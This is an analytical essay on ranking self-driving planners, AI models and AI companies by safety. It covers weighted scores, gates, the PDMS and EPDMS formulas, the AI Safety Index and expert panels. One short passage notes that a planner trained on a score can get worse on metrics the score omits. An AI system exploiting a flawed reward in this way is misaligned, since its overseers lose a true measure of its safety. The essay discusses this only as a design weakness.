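# Ranking driving planners and AI systems on safety: a formula fixed in advance or expert judgement

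## The problem of turning several safety measurements into one ranking

A safety ranking orders competing systems by how well they did on tests. With a single test, the results determine the order. But self-driving software, AI models and AI companies go through many tests, and a system that leads on one often trails on another, so the results alone don't settle the order. Some people write down a formula for combining the results before the tests run, while others ask experts to judge all the results together. A third group excludes every system below a safety minimum and sees little need to rank the rest in strict order.

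### What the tests measure

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the vehicle's path and speed. In the usual design, perception software finds the cars, cyclists and road edges around the vehicle, and prediction software estimates where the moving ones are heading. The planner then outputs a trajectory, a list of positions and headings for the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering and acceleration. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built the nuPlan benchmark around this chain, with 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. Newer "end-to-end" planners produce a trajectory directly from camera images. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduces a benchmark of the same name for testing them. The planner receives sensor data up to one moment and outputs a four-second path that it can't revise. A simulator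 then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording.

Both benchmarks check collisions, leaving the road, near misses, progress and comfort. A collision counts only if the planner could have been at fault. In nuPlan, for example, hitting a stopped car counts, but being rear-ended does not. A vehicle leaves the road when any part of it crosses the edge of the drivable area. For near misses, the software projects the vehicles forward at their current speed and heading and checks how soon they would collide. *iPad* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end driving model, gives NAVSIM's near-miss limit as one second. It also gives a comfort limit of 8.37 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of a reference distance.

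*ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that simulates traffic, still reports all five of these metrics, along with whether the vehicle keeps to the permitted direction of travel. It lists this sixth result in a separate column and leaves it out of the overall score. Whoever designs a score must choose which measurements to include before deciding how much each one counts.

The measurements are more varied for AI models and the companies that make them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators are benchmark results, such as a model's score on Stanford's HELM Safety tests. Some concern safeguards, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safety features out of its model. Others concern governance, such as the quality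 of a company's whistleblowing policy or whether it has signed the EU's code of practice. The indicators have no common unit, because some are percentages, some are yes-or-no answers and some are judgements about policy documents.

### Three planners and no order

In an invented example, three planners drive the same 1,000 scenes. The columns below show, in order, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision, the average share of the reference distance covered, and the share of scenes that stayed within the comfort limits.

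| Planner | Collision-free share | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Planner A is cautious. It collides in 10 scenes and covers only 70 per cent of the distance. Planner C covers nearly all of the distance but collides in 70 scenes. Planner B is between the two.

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Dominance settles an order without any opinion about which metric matters more, which is why the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, a manual for British civil servants, puts the check for it before any step that asks people for their preferences. Here the check turns up nothing. On collisions and on comfort the order runs A, B, C, and on progress it runs C, B, A. Each planner beats each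 of the others somewhere, so dominance rules out none of the six possible orders. (Had nobody measured progress, A would have dominated both of the others.)

In real results too, the top entry may not dominate the others. In one part of the first nuPlan contest, a simulation in which other traffic did not react, AutoHorizon beat Pegasus on all eight published metrics, so their order needs no further argument. But the winner, CS Tu, did not dominate AutoHorizon: it was ahead on collisions, 0.988 to 0.963, but behind on comfort, 0.919 to 0.990, and very slightly behind on progress. Among the AI companies, Anthropic leads five of the Future of Life Institute's six domains, but it does not dominate OpenAI, which leads the sixth, risk assessment.

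### From metrics to a score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) divide the scoring of a planner into four steps: the simulator executes the trajectory, the benchmark measures the resulting motion, a rule maps each measurement to a sub-score, and a formula combines the sub-scores. Most of the dispute is about the last two steps.

A sub-score is a metric on a common scale, usually 0 to 1, and normalisation is the rule that puts it there. The three columns above already run from 0 to 1, so the example uses the simplest normalisation, which leaves them unchanged. That is still a choice, and someone who thinks no serious planner collides in more than a tenth of scenes might instead map 0.90 to 0 and 1.00 to 1. The collision sub-scores of A, B and C would then go from 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, making the gaps ten times as wide even though the number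 of collisions is the same.

The two driving benchmarks measure progress against different references. nuPlan divides a planner's progress by that of the human driver in the recording, so a planner that copied the human exactly would score 1. NAVSIM divides it by an estimate of how far a rule-based reference planner could safely have gone, and the human drivers score 87.5 out of 100 on this measure.

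A weight is the factor that sets how much one sub-score adds to a weighted average. With sub-scores s and weights w for collisions, progress and comfort, the average is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Compared with A, B scores 0.02 lower on collision-free share and 0.05 lower on comfort, but 0.15 higher on progress. B ranks higher exactly when 0.15·w₂ is larger than 0.02·w₁ + 0.05·w₃. The weights therefore work as exchange rates, and whoever sets them decides how much progress makes up for one more collision, whether or not they think of it that way.

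Compensation means that a good result on one metric offsets a bad result on another. Most people accept this between progress and comfort. It is more troubling for planner C, which collides in seven scenes out of a hundred and could still move up the ranking by driving further.

A gate is a sub-score that limits that by multiplying the rest, so that a failure cuts the total score or sets it to zero. Driving benchmarks apply gates scene by scene. In NAVSIM, an at-fault collision with another road user, or a departure from the road, multiplies the scene's score by 0, and a collision with a static object multiplies it by 0.5. *WA-JEPA* (2026), another driving-model paper that uses the benchmark, states that one safety violation drives the score to zero, while the remaining terms trade off against each other. Under such a gate, C would score zero in its 70 collision scenes, however far it drove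 in them.

However, gates stop high scores from offsetting a failure only within the same scene. The benchmark then averages over all scenes, so C's scores in the other 930 can still outweigh the 70 zeros.

A planner can also have better averages than another on every metric and still rank lower. In that same part of the nuPlan contest, an entry called AID had better averages than Pegasus on all eight metrics, but Pegasus got the higher overall score, 0.817 to 0.809. Scoring scene by scene can produce such a result. A planner that hits a car and leaves the road in the same scene loses the score for one scene, while a planner that does so in separate scenes loses the scores for two, even though their averages for collisions and road departures are identical. A reader cannot always recover the published order from a table of averages like the one for A, B and C, because it leaves out information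 the benchmark used.

A ranking can also do without exchange rates between measurements. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) orders candidate trajectories by a safety score first and uses distance only to break ties, so greater efficiency can't make up for a lower safety score.

Finally, a rule is pre-specified if its makers fixed and recorded it before anyone had seen the results to be ranked. It is too late to pre-specify a rule for A, B and C, because their results are already in the table and anyone who proposes weights can work out which planner those weights favour.

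### Three uses of a ranking

People who argue about rankings often have different uses in mind, and a procedure that suits one use can be wrong for another.

The first use is comparing research systems. The 2024 NAVSIM contest drew 463 entries from 143 teams, too many for a panel to study each at length. This use calls for a rule that is easy to apply, public and the same for everyone. A mistaken order does limited harm, but researchers need to know when a difference is real. The four planners in the NAVSIM paper's main comparison that used camera or laser data scored between 83.4 and 84.0 out of 100. Training one of them, TransFuser, three times from different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.56. That is about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores, so the order of the planners means very little.

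A ranking is not enough to decide whether to release a system, because even the highest-ranked one may be unfit to use. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) reports a case from driver monitoring, where a camera system checks whether the driver's eyes are open. Two of the six models tested were fast enough but failed the safety-related screen, and the other four failed both requirements. The paper concluded that none was eligible, which is more useful for a release decision than knowing which model a weighted score would have ranked first.

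A release decision also depends on how closely the test resembles real driving. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for rare driving situations, warns that its score does not measure safety when other road users react to the vehicle. The amount of testing behind a good result matters too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), which concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, points out that the upper bound on risk remains above zero even when no errors are observed. By the standard calculation, a planner with no collisions in 1,000 independent scenes could still have a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

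Zhu and colleagues note that driving scores increasingly serve as rewards, the signal that a learning system adjusts itself to increase, or as the criterion by which a planner picks among candidate trajectories. Flaws in a score matter far more in these uses than in a contest. Leaving a metric out of the formula hardly matters if all the planners happen to behave well on it, but a planner trained to raise the score can get worse on that metric without losing any reward. Pass-or-fail sub-scores have a related weakness. A ride just inside the comfort limit earns as much as a very smooth one, so the reward does not favour smoother driving within the limit.

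### Formula or judgement, before or after

Combining several safety measurements into one ranking involves two separate choices. One is whether a formula or a person combines the measurements, and the other is whether the method of combining them is settled before or after the results are in. All four combinations occur, or easily could, but the dispute is usually described as formula against judgement, which treats the two choices as one.

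NAVSIM ranks entries with a formula fixed in advance. Its weights came from a 2023 contest, so they predate the 463 entries. But someone could just as easily write a formula afterwards, by trying several sets of weights on a finished table of results and publishing the set that looks best. That formula would look just as objective, but it wouldn't prevent them from choosing weights to get the ranking they want.

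Lonkar prescribes no universal weights and treats weights, tolerances and acceptance limits as judgements about risk in a particular application, which people must make before they examine the test results. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts made their judgements after seeing the evidence, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. This procedure is still partly a formula, since the institute takes a plain average of the experts' grades within each domain and then of the domain scores.

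Formulas don't get rid of judgement either. Karnchanachari and colleagues call their scoring rule "an initial proposal" and say that they tuned it by hand. nuReasoning describes its default weights as "not a uniquely optimal choice". In both cases people exercised judgement once for all systems instead of separately for each one. That may well be an improvement, but an argument for it has to show why judging once is better.

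### Three positions

Supporters of a formula fixed in advance want its normalisation, weights and gates recorded before the results exist, then applied to every system without exception. This lets anyone recompute the ranking and stops people from adjusting it to favour a particular system.

Supporters of expert balancing doubt that one set of weights fits all cases, so they want people to weigh the metrics case by case. Whether B's extra progress is worth its 20 extra collisions depends on what it hit, how hard, and where it will drive. In their view, experts should see the evidence before they decide what matters most.

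Under the limits-first position, systems that fail a safety minimum drop out before any comparison, however well they perform on other measures. A full ranking of the remaining systems is often unwarranted. British government guidance on choosing between spending options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, follows a similar order. Officials first discard the options that fail the critical standards, then weigh and rank the rest only if none of them dominates.

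These positions differ on four questions. First, what do the weights mean, and would a reasonable change in them alter the ranking? If it would, a fixed formula reflects little more than its makers' preferences. Second, what happens to a score once developers tune their systems to it? Third, do experts who weigh the evidence case by case judge better than a simple rule? The case for expert balancing depends heavily on the answer. Fourth, does fixing the rule in advance prevent convenient choices, or only move them to an earlier stage, when fewer people are checking?

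## The case for a formula fixed in advance

Supporters of a fixed formula can point to nuScenes, an older set of recorded drives on which many researchers tested end-to-end planners before NAVSIM. It had no standard way of scoring planners. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues describe in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* how papers used the same names for metrics but differed in how they averaged over time, which objects they ignored, which frames they skipped and how fine a grid they used to detect collisions. A planner could therefore have a lower collision rate than its rival only because its makers had used a different grid.

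Research on simulated traffic had the same problem. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) compared 13 earlier ways of evaluating simulated road users and found little agreement on what to measure. They also explain that one metric isn't enough, because the collision rate, for example, falls to zero if none of the simulated vehicles moves. A useful score therefore has to combine several measurements, and a fair comparison has to combine them in the same way for every system.

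### One rule for thousands of scenes

A computer can apply a formula to far more scenes than a panel could study. NAVSIM's public test set holds about 12,000 samples, according to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model. A person who spent one minute on each would need 200 hours to score one planner, and might well be less strict by the end than at the start. The simulator works out the consequences of each planned path in steps of a tenth of a second, and the same path always gets the same score.

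Other people can also check the result without asking the benchmark's designers how they weighed one result against another. NAVSIM's scoring code is public, and *S2Planner* (2026), another driving-model paper, gives the address of the exact file. Zhu and colleagues used the official scoring on planners that other teams had released, then rescored the same paths with NAVSIM's second formula. Autoware, an open-source self-driving project, adapted that second formula to its own maps and software and documented how in *EPDMS Metrics*.

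Checking a total score still requires the results for each scene, not just the averages. In *nuReasoning*, the planner Alpamayo-1.5 has a score of 50.5, but applying the paper's formula to the planner's published average sub-scores gives 48.5.

Supporters also point to studies outside driving in which statistical rules predicted outcomes better than experts did, and to the practice of registering an analysis before seeing the data. Even without these, the consistency, cost and openness of the driving benchmarks are a strong argument for a fixed formula.

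### Gates multiplied by a weighted average

The standard formula comes from nuPlan, where Karnchanachari and colleagues score each scene by multiplying the gates together, then multiplying the result by a weighted average of the other sub-scores. The four gates cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic, and failing to make progress. The weighted sub-scores are time to collision, which is the near-miss check (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4), and comfort (2). nuPlan bases its thresholds on legal requirements and on how people normally drive.

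*NAVSIM* took its formula from PDM-Closed, the planner with which CS Tu won the 2023 nuPlan contest. PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths, scores each one with a shortened form of nuPlan's formula, and follows the best. The shortened form leaves out the speed limit, because the candidates already keep to it, and the gate for making progress, because checking it requires knowing what the human driver did. *NAVSIM* named this scoring function the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, after the planner.

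Dauner and colleagues also tried adding sub-scores for driving direction and the speed limit, but dropped them because they had technical problems or made little difference. They left out traffic lights because the labels often wrongly showed human drivers running red lights.

That left two gates and three weighted sub-scores:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Sub-score | Role | Possible values |
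|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Gate | 1 for none; 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 0 |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Gate | 1 if every corner of the vehicle stays on the drivable area; otherwise 0 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Weight 5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.9 seconds; otherwise 0 |
| Comfort (C) | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

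The planner's own vehicle, called "ego" in this literature, is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or makes contact with its side while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane. The time-to-collision check looks ahead in steps of 0.3 seconds, so the limit is 0.9 seconds rather than the one second given in the iPad paper.

### What one scene is worth

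Suppose a planner passes both gates, keeps a safe distance and drives smoothly, but covers only 80 per cent of the reference distance. Its score for the scene is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92.

If the planner covers the full distance but comes too close to another car, the near-miss check contributes nothing, so the score is (5 + 0 + 2) / 12, or 7/12. A planner that keeps a safe distance and drives smoothly but makes no progress gets (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, which is also 7/12. One near miss therefore lowers the score as much as making no progress. An uncomfortable ride lowers it by 2/12, as much as losing 40 per cent of the progress.

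Hitting a static object halves the score for the rest of the scene, so an otherwise perfect drive scores 0.5. But a car about to hit a traffic cone will usually fail the near-miss check first, so a more realistic score is half of 7/12, or about 0.29.

The same arithmetic works across scenes, because the benchmark averages them. A planner that hits another car loses the whole point for that scene, while one that safely stands still loses 5/12. Standing still in twelve scenes therefore lowers the average score as much as hitting a car in five. Many people would object to that ratio, and I suspect few of those who cite PDMS results have calculated it. But anyone can calculate it from the one-line formula and then propose a different formula. This is an advantage over a panel whose members may not know how much progress they would give up to avoid a collision.

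### What the second version added

In 2025 NAVSIM's second version brought in the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out its general form, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it with the weights filled in:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The two new gates are driving direction compliance (DDC), which can be 0, 0.5 or 1 and penalises driving the wrong way, and traffic light compliance (TLC), which is 0 or 1. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) also describes two new weighted sub-scores, both pass-or-fail. Lane keeping (LK) fails a vehicle that stays too far from the middle of its lane for too long, except at intersections, where the mapped centre lines may be unreliable. Extended comfort (EC) compares a planner's successive plans and fails them if their acceleration or jerk differs too much. The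 earlier comfort check remains and is now called history comfort (HC).

The second version also gives the planner a 1 on any check where the human driver in the recording scored 0, whatever the planner did. For example, if the driver spent several seconds away from the middle of the lane while steering around a parked van, a planner that does the same loses nothing for lane keeping. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* says this exemption is meant to avoid penalising manoeuvres that the situation justified.

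The exemption also helps with faulty labels. If an error in the data makes it look as though the human driver ran a red light, the benchmark no longer penalizes the planner for that light. Such errors had kept traffic lights out of the first version. But the exemption applies even if the planner broke the rule for a different reason than the human driver did, or broke it more seriously. When the human driver really did run a red light, a planner that does so more dangerously still gets full marks on that check.

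On one of its test sets, the second version scores each planner in two stages. The planner first drives the recorded scene, then plans again from several artificial follow-up scenes. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-up scores, in which closer follow-up scenes count for more. Because the two are multiplied, good driving in one stage can't fully make up for bad driving in the other. For example, a planner with 0.9 in the first stage and an average of 0.8 in the second gets 0.72.

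The three formulas look alike but can give very different scores for the same behaviour. The table assumes that everything not mentioned is perfect and that the human driver broke no rules.

| What happens in the scene | nuPlan | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent progress | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Near miss, full progress | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Safe, but no progress | 0 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
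| Collision with a static object | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score in the third row changes most. nuPlan gives zero to a planner that stays put when it should have moved, because making progress is a gate. PDMS has no such gate, so the same behaviour earns more than half marks, and EPDMS raises the score further because its new sub-scores give progress less weight. There may be good reasons for this, and PDMS already makes an allowance when even the reference planner could have covered less than five metres. Still, whether a car that blocks the road deserves 0 or 0.69 is a question about values, and the missing gate originated in a practical problem in one contest entry. People can see this because all three formulas are public.

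Publishing the sub-scores next to the total also helps. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, added street-level photographs of the road ahead to four existing planners and reported all nine EPDMS sub-scores for each. The two-stage total for one planner, DrivoR, rose from 48.9 to 49.6 out of 100. In the follow-up scenes, its progress sub-score rose from 59.0 to 70.5, but its collision sub-score fell from 91.8 to 87.2. A reader who cares mostly about collisions can reasonably decide that the original planner was better.

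### How designers justify their weights

The designers of these scores usually give short reasons for their weights. In the 2023 Waymo challenge, teams built simulated road users, and Montali and colleagues scored how closely the simulated behaviour matched real traffic. The score was a weighted average of nine measurements, with no gates. The organisers set the weights by hand, giving collisions and road departures each twice the weight of any other measurement "in the interest of promoting safety". If the weights follow that description exactly, those two measurements carry 4/11 of the total weight, or about 36 per cent.

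The aim is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the factor should be two rather than three or five. It also fits the challenge less well than it appears to, because the collision measurement rewards simulated drivers for colliding about as often as real ones do. A higher weight therefore favours realism, not simply fewer collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that some teams had designed their methods to minimise collisions, even though distracted drivers and close calls are part of real traffic.

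*nuReasoning* gives a fuller explanation. Its score for a clip is

NPS = NC × DA × (0.3·EP + 0.2·C + 0.5·HL)

where NPS stands for the nuReasoning planning score, DA is the drivable-area gate and HL is human-likeness. Human-likeness depends on how far the planned path ends from where the human driver actually was after five seconds. A gap of up to 1 metre scores 1 and a gap of 8 metres or more scores 0, with a smooth curve in between, so a gap of 4.5 metres scores 0.5.

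Human-likeness gets the largest weight because the right behaviour in rare situations depends heavily on context, and the human driver's path is the best available guide to it. Comfort gets the smallest weight so that smoothness doesn't dominate the result. The paper calls these weights an "operating point" and also reports results under four other sets. The same version of its own planner came first every time, although some versions with close scores changed order.

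These choices can give safe plans low scores. If the human driver covered at least 8 metres, a car that safely stands still scores 0 for both progress and human-likeness, which leaves it with 0.2. PDMS would give it 0.58. A safe plan can also lose half the marks for ending 8 metres from where the human driver did. The underlying problem, which *nuReasoning* acknowledges, is that one recorded path can't represent every safe alternative. The formula also has no near-miss check, so a plan that narrowly avoids a cyclist loses no marks directly for the near miss.

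Designers also differ on whether safety failures should multiply the score. nuPlan, NAVSIM and nuReasoning all use gates, and *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the CARLA simulator's driving score as also combining route completion with penalties for violations. The Waymo challenge relied on larger weights alone, so good results on other measurements could still make up for unrealistic collisions. I think gates are easier to defend for scoring planners. Someone still has to judge which failures are serious enough, but nobody has to decide how many metres of progress make up for a collision in the same scene.

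### A formula for AI models

The same approach can work for AI models, but measuring their behaviour is harder. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the items under the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

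Models may have seen the original test items during training, so the published wording doesn't count towards the score. The researchers instead vary each item in four ways, for example by changing its wording or by asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in an invented workplace setting, complete with documents and a conversation history. The results give each model a safety score from 0 to 100, which the dashboard then combines with a measure of how capable the model is:

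score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. At w = 0 only safe behaviour counts, and at w = 1 only capability counts, with more capable models scoring lower. The idea is that the same bad behaviour is more dangerous in a more capable system.

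This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies its ingredients where an ordinary average adds them. With equal weights, ingredients of 20 and 80 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 40. If either ingredient is 0, the result is 0, as long as both have some weight. A high ingredient can still make up for a low one, but this gets harder as the low one approaches zero, so the geometric mean lies between a weighted average and a gate.

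The slider can easily change the order. If one hypothetical model scores 90 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 70 and 20, the first leads by 90 to 70 at w = 0, but the second leads by about 75 to 60 at w = 0.5. The order switches at roughly w = 0.27, so a user can't settle the ranking without deciding how much capability should count.

Users can also choose between the average result and the worst case, which counts only the lowest score for each item. Switching to the worst case lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have nearly equal averages, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. The worst-case scores should matter much more to someone choosing a model for a setting where people will keep rephrasing a harmful request.

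This dashboard is as open as supporters of formulas want, but it doesn't commit anyone to a setting in advance. A company could still publish whichever setting favours its own model, unless somebody fixed the weight and the choice between average and worst case before the results came in.

The inputs are also harder to make objective than those in a driving simulator, which can calculate from geometry whether two vehicles overlap. For many items, two language models grade the answers against written criteria. Emmerson and colleagues compared the models' grades with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 for one model and 0.79 for the other, against 0.82 between the two human raters. These results are encouraging, but the comparison covers fewer than a hundred answers. Anyone can repeat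 the final calculation exactly, but the grades used in it still depend on judgement.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate their understanding of it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave themselves a 4 or 5 for knowing what the score meant, but only 14 did for the weights and 10 for knowing what the score does not represent. The sample is small, and people often overrate their understanding, so actual understanding may be lower. Writing down the value choices lets readers dispute them, but many may still look only at the grade.

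### Are the weights arbitrary?

The most common objection to all these formulas is that somebody made the weights up. PDMS is open to this objection, since the history of its weights doesn't justify them. Karnchanachari and colleagues weighted nuPlan's metrics by importance, CS Tu reused those weights to choose between its own candidate paths, and NAVSIM took them from CS Tu. Progress kept its weight of 5 throughout, even though the two benchmarks measure it against different references.

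Supporters can reply that an expert's ranking also implies weights, and that these are no less arbitrary for being unwritten. Of the three invented planners in the previous section, B has 2 percentage points fewer collision-free scenes than A but 15 points more progress. It has 4 points more collision-free scenes than C but 13 points less progress. Leaving comfort aside, an expert who ranks B first treats one point of collision-free scenes as worth between 3.25 and 7.5 points of progress, perhaps without ever having thought about an exchange rate. Below that range C would rank above B, and above it A would.

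Emmerson and colleagues note that companies that publish safety results for their own models typically choose internally which benchmarks to report and how to combine them. Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, and readers may never learn that it existed.

This reply convinces me that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the choice, but it gives no reason to think that 5, 5 and 2 are the right numbers. It also assumes that an expert trades progress against collisions at one rate. An expert who looks at individual scenes may want a different rate for scraping a bollard at walking pace than for hitting a cyclist at speed, and a formula with two levels of collision can't capture much of that difference.

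An advantage of written weights is that people can correct them. NAVSIM's designers published a list of what the first version left out, and the second version added two of those items, driving direction and traffic lights, as gates. Critics probably could not correct a panel in this way if it never recorded its reasons.

But every correction makes older results harder to compare with new ones. An early update to NAVSIM changed how it calculates progress, and a later fix changed how EPDMS applies the exemption for human drivers. *DriveFuture* (2026) therefore reports results from before and after that fix under separate labels. The formula is fixed only within a version, so anyone comparing scores from two papers has to check that both used the same one.

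## The case for expert balancing

NAVSIM's formula takes 5/12 off a planner's score when the car makes no progress, wherever the car is. Supporters of expert balancing think this is a flaw in fixed weights. A car that waits too long on a quiet side street is a nuisance, but one stopped just past a motorway exit could cause a serious crash, and an expert who looks at the scene can tell the difference.

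Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, makes this distinction when deciding whether to put new driving software on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company checks separately for stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and trips that end with staff recovering the car. The rates it accepts also depend on how many cars it plans to run. A benchmark designer could copy some of this by adding a sub-score for stops near fast roads, but would have to think of each case before running the tests.

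The importance of one result can also depend on another. When the Future of Life Institute's panel graded Meta, it found the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper. But Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways, and a good policy does little good if employees are afraid to use it. A weighted average would count the policy the same either way. Multiplying the policy's score by a score for the company's conduct would solve this, but again only if somebody had foreseen the problem.

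Missing evidence is harder for a formula to handle. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some of the institute's reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation either. A formula needs a rule for such gaps. If it enters a zero, it treats missing evidence as proof of bad practice, and if it skips the indicator, a company can raise its average by disclosing less. An expert can ask why the evidence is missing. To help its reviewers do this, the institute gave them a summary of Chinese regulation, since Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety pledges partly because their regulators work differently.

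Some serious matters have no usable metric. The institute says that its benchmarks miss harms including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, effects on education and the concentration of power, and that safety culture is also hard to measure. Reviewers can still consider such matters. They lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark results because of lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to deaths.

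Finally, outsiders can ask an expert for reasons and dispute them. The designer of a formula can explain the weights, but may be unable to say why they suit a case nobody anticipated.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's staff chose the 37 indicators for the July 2026 index. They kept 35 from the previous edition and added one on major safety incidents and one on military use. For the safety frameworks domain, they used indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings.

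The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The other four did not, and the institute could not independently verify what any company said about itself.

Seven reviewers received this evidence, arranged by indicator. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger are academics who work on AI and its risks. Robert Trager studies international governance, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

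Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain. The grading scales described absolute standards, so a company couldn't earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals. Reviewers set their own weights within a domain, so one could treat a company's record with whistleblowers as the most important part of governance, while another could focus more on its legal structure. They could also write justifications and recommendations. The institute quotes from these but keeps the individual grades confidential.

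The institute then combines the grades by formula. It converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for F. It takes unweighted averages, first within each domain and then across all six.

Every domain therefore has the same weight, and there are no gates. A good result on information sharing can make up for a bad one on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

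Weighting domains equally does not weight indicators equally, because information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, technical safety research would make up 1/24 of that reviewer's contribution to the overall score, and publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) 1/60. Research would count two and a half times as much as publishing the prompt, although nobody had decided that it should.

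| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
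| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Parts of this order would hold under any choice of domain weights. For example, Anthropic has a higher letter grade than Mistral in every domain, so no weighting could put Mistral ahead. Unlike the order, the absolute grades also show that the panel thinks even the leader deserves only a C+.

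The ranking of Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud is much less well supported. The two companies have the same published letter grades in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in the other, governance.

The likely explanation is that each letter covers a range of scores. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI's 0.65 is an F, as is any other average from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai must have scored slightly higher than xAI in at least one domain where both companies have the same letter.

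The 0.01 gap in the overall score corresponds to a difference of only about 0.06 points in the sum of the six domain scores. Suppose Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.2 points in governance. Giving governance 1.3 times the weight of each other domain would then bring the two companies level, and any higher weight would reverse their order. A single reviewer could also reverse it. A D- instead of an F for Alibaba Cloud in one domain would have raised its overall score by at least 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, which is more than the published gap. It makes more sense to treat the two companies as tied.

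Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one, with a score 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place.

### Release decisions at Waymo and the AI companies

Waymo uses expert balancing to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for this decision. Some cover the software's driving, including how often it is likely to crash and whether it follows the rules of the road. Others cover the engineering work behind it, including whether staff have analysed the hazards they identified and dealt with known faults.

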